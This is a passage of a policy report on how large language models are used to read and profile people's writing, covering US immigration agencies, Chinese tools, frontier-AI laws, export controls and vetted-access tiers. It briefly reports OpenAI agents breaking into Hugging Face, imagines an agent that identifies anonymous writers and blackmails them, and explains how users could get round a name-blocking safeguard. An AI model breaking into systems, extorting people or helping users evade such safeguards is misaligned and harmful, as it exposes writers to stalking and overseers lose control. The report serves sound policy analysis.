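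The documents do show that the government has made much more text available to read. Since June 2025, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to set their social media profiles to public, and in December the State Department extended this requirement to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants. In a cable about applicants travelling to Harvard, the department told consular officers to consider whether a private account might be a sign of evasiveness. In February 2026 the White House budget office approved a plan to collect five years of social media identifiers on immigration forms, which would affect more than three million people a year.

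On October 1, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the unions' case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The unions may therefore still learn which tools the agencies use. The ruling concerned whether the unions could sue and whether the court could hear the case, so their account of the programme remains an allegation.

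### Police, intelligence agencies and other governments

DHS's inventory covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, and the federal duty to publish one does not apply to city police forces. Procurement notices supply some of the missing information. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) records an October 2025 notice about contractors who would research people through commercial databases and social media. The notice was a request for information, so it does not show that anyone was hired.

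Evidence about intelligence work is mostly second-hand. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, cites press investigations which reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, used by the US military, had incorporated an LLM to search and summarise intelligence reports, but adds that the extent of its use remains unclear. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, describe two NATO research groups on the subject and conclude that summarising is among the tasks LLMs could readily do for armed forces. Their material came partly from asking Microsoft's Copilot what it could be used for, so the paper is evidence of interest, not deployment. On the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New York Times report that the government wanted permission to analyse bulk commercial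 data on Americans, which does not show that it had begun doing so.

The firmest evidence for China is an OpenAI report from February 2025, when the company banned accounts it attributed to China. Hussain recounts that the operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would find human rights demonstrations on social media and pass the results to Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. This shows that somebody was building such a tool and hoping to sell it, but not that the authorities bought it or that an LLM read the posts. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a human rights report, Wisniak (2025) says Chinese censorship already combines machine learning with predefined keywords, and predicts that LLMs will make it more precise. Hussain also describes Russian software that detects banned text and identifies the people who share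 it, and Iranian tools for estimating public attitudes, but does not say that either relies on an LLM.

### Employers and platforms

In February 2024, CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta Air Lines and other large US employers were using software from the company Aware to monitor staff messages. Private employers have no duty to publish an inventory of their AI tools, so outsiders can rarely tell what such software infers about individual workers or whether it uses an LLM to read their messages. ICE, a public employer, has disclosed more. It began screening job applicants' résumés with AI in January 2026 and had retired the tool by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

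Platforms analyse text because they receive more posts than people can review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it had started using LLMs to get a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. Wisniak writes that an effective moderation system needs examples from the platform where it will run, but that some platforms' privacy policies forbid them to collect the necessary data. Protecting people better from abuse can therefore mean reading more of everyone's messages. Wisniak is more worried that governments will turn moderation systems into surveillance systems. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, accepts that governments could "theoretically" compel companies to enforce local speech restrictions with generative AI. Neither Wisniak nor the partnership names a government that has done so with an LLM.

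### One instruction, two users

Most text analysis has nothing to do with policing. Lawyers use software to find which of a client's documents the other side is entitled to see, and a federal court in New York accepted the practice in 2012, well before today's LLMs. Fraud investigators look for insurance claims with nearly identical wording. Hospital researchers search doctors' notes for patients who might suit a clinical trial. A reporter could give a model the dossiers on the five students and ask which allegations were repeated without being checked. This kind of analysis covers named people, often without their consent, and it can expose official misconduct.

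Ordinary uses of these tools often involve the same operation as the uses people fear. Suppose a phone company's customer-service team tells a model to read a million messages, mark each writer's attitude towards the new billing system as friendly, neutral or hostile, give a one-sentence reason, and list the most hostile first. A political police force could give the same instructions, with "the government" in place of "the new billing system". For both users, the model marks this message as hostile: "Third time this month. I've had enough, and I'm telling everyone I know." The company's agent rings the customer and offers a refund, while the police officer looks up who owns the account.

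The errors are the same too. Suppose a million messages each have a different writer, and 1 per cent of the writers are hostile. If the model identifies 97 per cent of them but wrongly marks 3 per cent of everyone else, its list will contain 9,700 hostile writers and 29,700 who are not, so about three-quarters of the list will be wrong. The company will have made many unnecessary phone calls, which customers may even appreciate. The police will have a list of suspects who are mostly harmless and have no way to find out they are on it.

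DHS's own inventory had a similar pair of systems. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, used AskTSA to categorise travellers' queries and summarise their concerns for staff. The model at the ICE tip line also categorises and summarises messages. To treat the two systems differently, a lawmaker would have to consider factors outside the model, such as whether the user connects a message to a named person and what can happen to that person next.

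### Did the rules come late?

People often say that law lags behind technology. For text analysis this is only partly true, as five of the uses above show.

| Use | Earliest documented date | First rule aimed at AI | Older law that already applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP software that analyses social media | August 2023 (press report) | Duty to list AI uses, December 2020; safeguards, March 2024 | Privacy Act, 1974 |
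| ICE's LLM for sorting tips | May 2025 | Same | Privacy Act, 1974 |
| Review of foreign students' posts | March 2025 (role of AI reported, not documented) | Same | First Amendment, 1791 |
| ICE's screening of résumés | January 2026 | Same | Ban on job discrimination, covering federal employers since 1972 |
| Protest-monitoring tool intended for Chinese authorities | February 2025 | None known that restrains the authorities | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021, which allows processing for official duties |

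CBP's social media software gives the claim some support. The unions cite a 404 Media article from August 2023 about a tool that DHS used to detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts. An executive order from December 2020 already required DHS to list its AI systems, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did not require safeguards for AI that affects people's rights until seven months after the article. The longest lag in DHS's inventory is for ICE's "Hurricane Score", which has little to do with reading text. ICE introduced the score in February 2019 to predict whether immigrants awaiting a decision would abscond, almost two years before DHS even had to list such systems.

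ICE's tip line is different because OMB had already written safeguards when the line began using an LLM. In April 2025 OMB replaced them with similar ones for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. DHS labelled the tip system "not high-impact", so these steps aren't compulsory for it. DHS first presumed that the address-finding tool was high-impact, then decided it wasn't, reasoning that its output is not a principal basis for decisions.

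This reasoning has some merit, since an analyst can still open the original tip. But the model influences which tips the analyst opens first, and in the other case an officer may go to the address. Just Security criticised DHS for relying on human review in the same way under the earlier rules, because the output may still contribute to an investigation and people tend to defer to machines. DHS placed 183 of the 238 uses in the January inventory, or 77 per cent, outside the high-impact category. That probably explains much of Hendrix's finding that more than 80 per cent of the risk-management fields were empty.

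A rule can also exist for some time before anyone has to follow it. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to meet the new requirements or stop using the system. CBP's social media tool, which DHS does class as high-impact, had been running for a year when the January inventory listed its testing and impact assessment as still in progress. FedScoop found that ICE started using a translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025, but that the public inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed until DHS updated the entry in July 2026, three months after the deadline.

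The older laws are the strongest evidence against the idea that the rules came late. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and Wisniak notes that it treats inferences about a person as personal data even when they are false. The US Privacy Act restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out foreign students, and it makes an exception for law enforcement.

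The First Amendment helped some of the students, but only after the government had acted. According to the unions' complaint, a State Department official was concerned that Rümeysa Öztürk, one of the five people in the dossiers, might be punished without evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. The department revoked her visa anyway, and DHS arrested and detained her. Federal courts later found that the government was unlikely to defeat her claim of unlawful retaliation, and an immigration judge ended the deportation case because DHS had not proved that she could be removed.

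## Rules for dangerous capabilities: thresholds, risk lists and export controls

Since 2023, governments have also written rules for AI models themselves, which apply before anyone has used a model to read a message. The drafters were mostly thinking of biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and few of the laws and agreements mention surveillance or profiling. The EU's rules do mention privacy, but they largely let developers decide whether the risk is serious enough to assess.

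### Trigger, test and duty

These rules start with a trigger that identifies models powerful enough to worry about. The developer usually tests those models, but sometimes a government agency or an outside auditor does. Depending on the rule and the test results, the developer may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents, add safeguards or delay the release.

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has tested it. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives:

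6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, about 14 times as many, and the usual American one is 10^26, about 140 times as many. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 110 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the American one.

A rule can instead name a dangerous capability and apply to any model that has it. This is more direct, but someone has to list the capabilities and design a test for each.

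### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined the two. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". It gives three examples:

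- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations"
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The listed risks do not include surveillance or profiling. The words "such as" left the list open, so an official could have argued that a model able to unmask intelligence officers was a risk to security. It would have been much harder to argue this about a model able to unmask anonymous patients or tenants, because the definition has no catch-all clause on privacy or other rights.

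Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training plans, who held the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Drafters can therefore set a lower threshold for a field where smaller models are dangerous. A threshold of 10^23 for reading text would cover even the 8-billion-parameter model in the example above, along with many harmless ones.

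President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the legal news site Mondaq notes. Its threshold of 10^26 operations appears in later American laws and bills.

### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. (The Act's bans and its rules for high-risk uses are separate and apply to particular applications.)

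The law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to privacy. The definition covers harm to fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, mentions harm to privacy.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 Code that deals with systemic risk, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

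- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- "cyber offence", meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- "harmful manipulation", meaning the distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting"

The list does not include surveillance, and it includes profiling only as a means of manipulation. A model might infer from a woman's posts that she is lonely and short of money. The fourth risk covers a campaign that uses that inference to change how she and millions of others vote, but none of the four covers a landlord who uses it to refuse her a flat.

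The Code also has a residual clause. Signatories must look for other systemic risks under five headings, one of which is "risks to fundamental rights", and the examples they have to draw on include "privacy and the protection of personal data". A provider that applied this clause to deanonymization would go through these steps:

1. It puts deanonymization on a list of risks that its model could pose.
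2. It analyses the nature and sources of the risk. The Code's list of sources includes "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and the ability to process large volumes of data.
3. It decides whether the risk is systemic. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
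4. If the answer is yes, it tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it before going ahead.

Providers are most likely to exclude text analysis at the third step. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider can argue that a risk is not specific to those capabilities if weaker models pose it too. Wen and Li's results support this argument for web investigations, since two of their five best set-ups used open-weight models. Desai and colleagues' results weaken it for naming the author of a single text, which looks like a capability of the most advanced models because the newest model did much better than a slightly older one. A careful provider should therefore assess at least that risk. But the provider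 makes the first decision itself, and a test would cost money and might produce an embarrassing result.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, put the risks to privacy and other rights on an optional list, which CDT attributed to a narrow interpretation of the Act. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), objected that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final wording is somewhat stronger because signatories must draw on the examples, but privacy is still not on the list of specified risks.

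The experts who led the drafting want the scope to stay narrow. In a statement accompanying the final text, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They recommend that the European Commission raise the threshold or find a better one, and that it announce it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. This would keep the rules manageable but also give providers a stronger reason to leave out most text analysis.

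### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York define catastrophic risk by the scale of harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought it close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes both states' definitions as covering certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage.

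The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses almost the same definition as California. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

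- provides help, "not publicly available", with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon (California's version requires "expert-level assistance" and leaves out cyber weapons)
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Neither the bill nor SB 53 includes surveillance or profiling, and their definitions of catastrophic risk have no residual clause on fundamental rights.

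It is hard to think of a realistic misuse of text analysis that would meet this definition. If a man uses a model to find his former wife's address and kills her, one person has died, and a human committed the murder. If an insurer infers illness from people's posts and charges two million of them $600 more each, the losses total $1.2 billion, but they come from two million separate decisions, none of which involves the listed conduct. The most likely candidate is an AI agent that identifies anonymous writers and blackmails them on its own initiative, because extortion is on the list. Even then, the victims would have to lose more than $1 billion in what a court would accept as a single incident.

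Two exclusions narrow the bill further. One covers information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. If a model identifies someone from old posts, a developer could argue that this exclusion applies because the posts were public, but the victim could reply that nobody had published the connection between them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in *Reporters Committee*, though under a different law. The other exclusion covers any "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the bill would not restrain a federal agency that lawfully uses a model to read people's posts.

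The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with revenues above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one as having revenues above $5 billion and having spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit, and very large ones would also need an assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, so it could not bring smaller models under the law if they become more capable, as they have so far.

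A risk list can include civil liberties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that lists serious erosions of civil liberties as a risk, alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. The bill still applies only above a threshold of 10^26 operations, though, so a profiling firm could avoid it by using a smaller model.

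Neither approach is close to becoming federal law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the main addition to the bill under discussion was language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

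### Voluntary testing and the September accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. Its executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a testing scheme for models with "advanced cyber capabilities". The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

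Cyber capability is the order's only trigger, and the order has no catch-all clause on rights. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to consider other areas as well, but her examples were weapons of mass destruction and the automation of research, not surveillance.

Outsiders also cannot check how the scheme works, because the White House decided not to publish the detailed framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, August 2026). In September, advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

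Four days after the order, the president signed a national security memorandum that does mention surveillance. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the memorandum forbids using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. The rule covers how the government uses models, so it does not affect how developers test or release them. It also adds little to existing law, since unlawful surveillance was already banned and the government could still buy people's data where that is lawful.

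On September 29, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, so the title sounds more ambitious than the document is. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

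Mascellino lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks in the accord. The companies also promised that their tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An agent that identifies an anonymous writer by reading public web pages has not hacked anything, even if nobody asked it to identify the writer. The accord has no legal force, though the president called it morally binding. Its outside auditors might help protect privacy if the companies later added privacy to the accord.

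### Export controls

Export controls apply when a product leaves a country. The EU's are the only rules in this section with a specific category for surveillance. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on its main list, which includes certain equipment for intercepting communications. The regulation defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems.

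The word "analysing" could describe what an LLM does with a batch of intercepted messages, but general-purpose models are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. In guidance from 2024, the European Commission interpreted that phrase to mean that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose in developing the product, even if the product has other uses. A program that a company builds around a model so that a secret police force can search intercepted messages might well meet this condition.

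Under the regulation's catch-all clause, an exporter also needs a licence for a cyber-surveillance item that is not on the main list if the authorities warn that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intended use through its own checks must inform the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The clause covers only cyber-surveillance items, so the same "specially designed" condition applies. It would probably not cover a European company that sold a general text-analysis tool to a government that openly planned to find dissidents with it.

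A different article allows an EU country to require a licence for any unlisted dual-use item on human rights grounds, even if the item wasn't designed for surveillance. A government could use it to license exports of text-analysis software without waiting for the EU to change the definition. But companies might then move their sales to a more permissive member state, and customs officers cannot inspect a model that a foreign customer uses over the internet.

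In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for open-weight models and for companies from allied countries. The White House said it hoped to prevent abuses including mass surveillance, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but the licensing threshold was based only on training compute. Because the rule controlled only the transfer of weights, a foreign police force could still have sent text to a model running in the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

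### Why reading escapes these rules

Adding "surveillance" to the lists would not be enough, because reading differs from the dangers that these rules were designed for.

| | Biology | Cyber | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skill | Helping a non-expert make a weapon | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Inferring who wrote something, and what they are like |
| Who else needs it | Some biomedical researchers | Security staff and programmers | Almost every user |
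| Usual form of the harm | One release that could kill many people | One large attack, or a wave of them | Many small harms to separate people |
| Special trigger so far | 10^23 operations for biological sequence models (2023 order, revoked) | NSA's cyber tests (2026 order, voluntary) | None |

A developer can remove some dangerous biology from a model without most customers noticing, by leaving certain papers out of the training data or teaching the model to refuse certain questions. The Code of Practice encourages such targeted measures, though it acknowledges that reducing biological risks while preserving useful biomedical skills takes more work. Dangerous and useful skills overlap more in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether someone plans to repair it or exploit it.

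With text, the harmful and useful capabilities overlap almost completely. If a developer prevented a model from working out that a hospital worker who missed her train lives in London, the model would also be worse at answering her question about night buses. A developer can still train a model to refuse to name people, but the model would keep the ability to work out such details.

Compute thresholds fail for a simpler reason. Staab and colleagues demonstrated attribute inference in 2023, when no available model had used as many as 10^26 operations in training. The evidence is weaker for very small models, which did badly in Haman's sorting test, and some open-weight models are large enough to exceed the EU's threshold. But even an inaccurate model is good enough for an operator who doesn't mind mistakes, such as a police force that wants a long list of suspects.

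Klare describes how quickly control can be lost, even in cybersecurity. Anthropic and the government first tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar tools or would have them before long. Restricting access to a model is a separate approach, with its own difficulties.

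The definitions of harm are the hardest part to fix. A legislature could lower the threshold from 50 deaths to five and still not cover any cases of profiling, because people who lose a job or stop posting after someone reveals their identity have not been killed or injured and have usually lost no property. Small harms would be hard to add up because most of the people affected never find out that a model has read their writing.

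### Should these laws cover privacy at all?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act deliberately chose a narrow scope. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". This is sensible because if the ability to profile people from text triggered the duties, nearly every language model would qualify, and the few officials who understand biological weapons would spend their time reviewing customer-service software. The drafters of the EU Code were already worried about having too few expert staff to oversee the most advanced models.

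The harm from text analysis also depends mostly on what happens after the model answers. A test of the model cannot show whether its user is the phone company or the political police in the earlier example. Data protection, discrimination and surveillance laws can take account of who is asking and what they do with the answer. Biden's order made the same division, leaving privacy out of its definition of dangerous models and dealing separately with agencies' purchases of personal data.

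This argument is convincing for compute thresholds and casualty figures, but it assumes that the other laws protect people adequately. In the United States they often don't. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for private companies, and the Privacy Act does not protect foreign students. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for lawful federal activity makes sense only if federal surveillance law is adequate, and that law predates models that can read everything an agency has collected.

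The argument is weaker against testing. Developers that already have to test their most advanced models for biological and cyber risks could also measure how often those models correctly identify an anonymous writer, and how often they name the wrong person. Desai and colleagues and Wen and Li have shown how to run such tests, and the residual clause in the EU Code already gives regulators a basis for requesting them. CDT wanted to go further and require every signatory to assess privacy risks. Either change would give data protection authorities figures that they now have to take from academic papers, often after the model's release. However, publishing the results might help stalkers and governments choose a model.

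## Proposals to limit who can use a model

A developer or a government can also limit who may use a model without changing its abilities. AI companies already do this for hacking and biology, where they reserve the least restricted versions of their models for customers they have checked. To do the same for text analysis, a provider would need a function it could restrict without restricting ordinary reading, and a way to tell which customers would misuse it. The restriction would achieve little if rejected customers could find an equally good model elsewhere.

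### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, looks for misuse and then widens access. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the company feared people would use to write fake news and spam. It published a version about a twelfth of that size in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full-size model.

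Anthropic similarly limited who could use Claude Mythos in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations were given access first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later added roughly 150 more in over fifteen countries, and security teams and life scientists can now apply. OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Within days, the company offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

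Delaying a model's general release helps in cybersecurity because defenders with early access can repair their software before attackers get an equally strong model. A delay would help writers less, because they can't take back posts that others have already copied. It would be more useful to anyone about to publish. Lermen and colleagues suggest testing whether LLM agents can identify people in a dataset before the dataset is released, and a hospital or court with early access to a new model could run that test on its redacted records.

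### Hosting the model instead of releasing it

Most leading developers now use an arrangement that Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named "structured access" in 2022. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send in text and receive answers. The developer can then refuse certain requests, limit how many each customer sends, keep records and close accounts, none of which it can do once people have downloaded the model.

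Limiting who can use a model also requires stopping customers from copying it through its answers. In this kind of copying, called distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. A bill announced in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) would let AI companies share more information about distillation attacks.

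Hosting a model gives the provider an opportunity to control its use, including for text analysis, but does not guarantee control. Lermen and colleagues identified people using publicly available models and standard interfaces, and they think a moderately well-resourced attacker could do the same.

### Identity checks and tiers

The simplest control on a hosted model is to ask customers who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The rule would not have covered people who only use a finished model.

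AI companies' own checks do cover such users. Anthropic asks for proof of identity only in certain cases, such as for access to particular capabilities. *Identity verification on Claude* says that the user must then show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who applies for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

The companies ask for more than a name before they unlock sensitive functions, because a name doesn't show what a customer intends to do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company reorganised its cyber programme into two tiers in August, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out two tiers for biology.

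| Programme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks | Checks and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, and individuals such as independent researchers | Malware analysis, checking whether software flaws are real | Identity check; retention of data, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with proof of testing work; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | As above, plus staff background checks and controlled devices |
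| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | The most severe techniques | As above, plus a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on security work; more permissive cyber models | Identity check; continuous monitoring |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements; US university labs | Specialised biology models | Check on the organisation; stricter monitoring in the lower tier |

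Applicants must provide specific evidence. A firm that tests security by trying to break into systems can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

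OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. The contract also includes a question about a named person who oversees access, and it requires the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

The records matter because an approved customer can still misuse a model. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. By default, OpenAI does not exempt its approved cyber customers from data retention.

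The public and restricted versions can be almost the same model. Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three versions respond to a request to write attack code for a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers to check for vulnerable software instead. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for a smaller group, will write the code and run it against a live website.

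These safeguards have a large effect. According to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of the requests in one cybersecurity test with its normal safeguards on, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 per cent.

### Is there a function to lock?

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* lists the topics on which Claude Fable 5 passes a query to a weaker model: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Text analysis isn't among them. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the public Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half the anonymous peer reviews, so nobody would have needed vetted access to do this.

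A provider could restrict one narrow function, naming the real person behind an anonymous text. Most customers would never notice, although the restriction would inconvenience teachers who suspect plagiarism and historians. Users could also get around it easily by asking for the writer's employer, city and job title and then finding the name on the employer's website.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting such attempts because each stage of their system looks like ordinary use. A provider that also restricted summarising would lose most of its customers.

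Attribute inference is even harder to isolate. In the earlier example, the phone company and the political police give the model the same instruction, and the model needs the same skill to follow it. A security model can at least distinguish explaining a flaw from attacking a live website, but when a model infers attributes from text, the harmful step often comes only after it has answered.

### Which customers would pass?

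Security testers can show certificates and, more importantly, permission from the system's owner. Biologists usually work for an institution that supervises them. No comparable body certifies people to analyse other people's writing, and customers who want to do so have usually not asked the writer for permission.

A provider could require consent from the person who wrote the text, or approval from an ethics board. This would suit hospital research and some staff surveys, but not a reporter reading an official's old posts or a moderator assessing whether a threat is serious. Checks on users' identities and records could also miss a violent former partner, who may have a valid passport and no record that the provider could find.

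Vetting is more promising for companies that sell profiling to others. OpenAI bars its approved cyber customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product a customer offers, and asks what it does and who will use it. A similar rule for bulk text analysis would require a contractor such as Palantir to tell the model's provider which agencies it was supplying. The provider would then know about the use, though it might not object.

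### How far behind are the open-weight models?

A customer who fails the checks can download an open-weight model instead. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards from such models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from four to ten months, but they measure general ability or other skills, not text analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months on a broad index since January 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers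 can prepare a model for a public test.

The best evidence on text analysis itself is the experiment by Wen and Li, in which the gap almost disappeared. The five best set-ups did about equally well, and two of them used open-weight models.

The general estimates suggest the same for matching accounts. Lermen and colleagues used closed models from late 2025. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months at this task too, they reached that level between spring and autumn 2026. They may take a little longer to match closed models at naming the author of a single text. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so the same lag gives a date between March and September 2027. This is a rough guess, because the skill depends heavily on whose writing a developer included in the training data.

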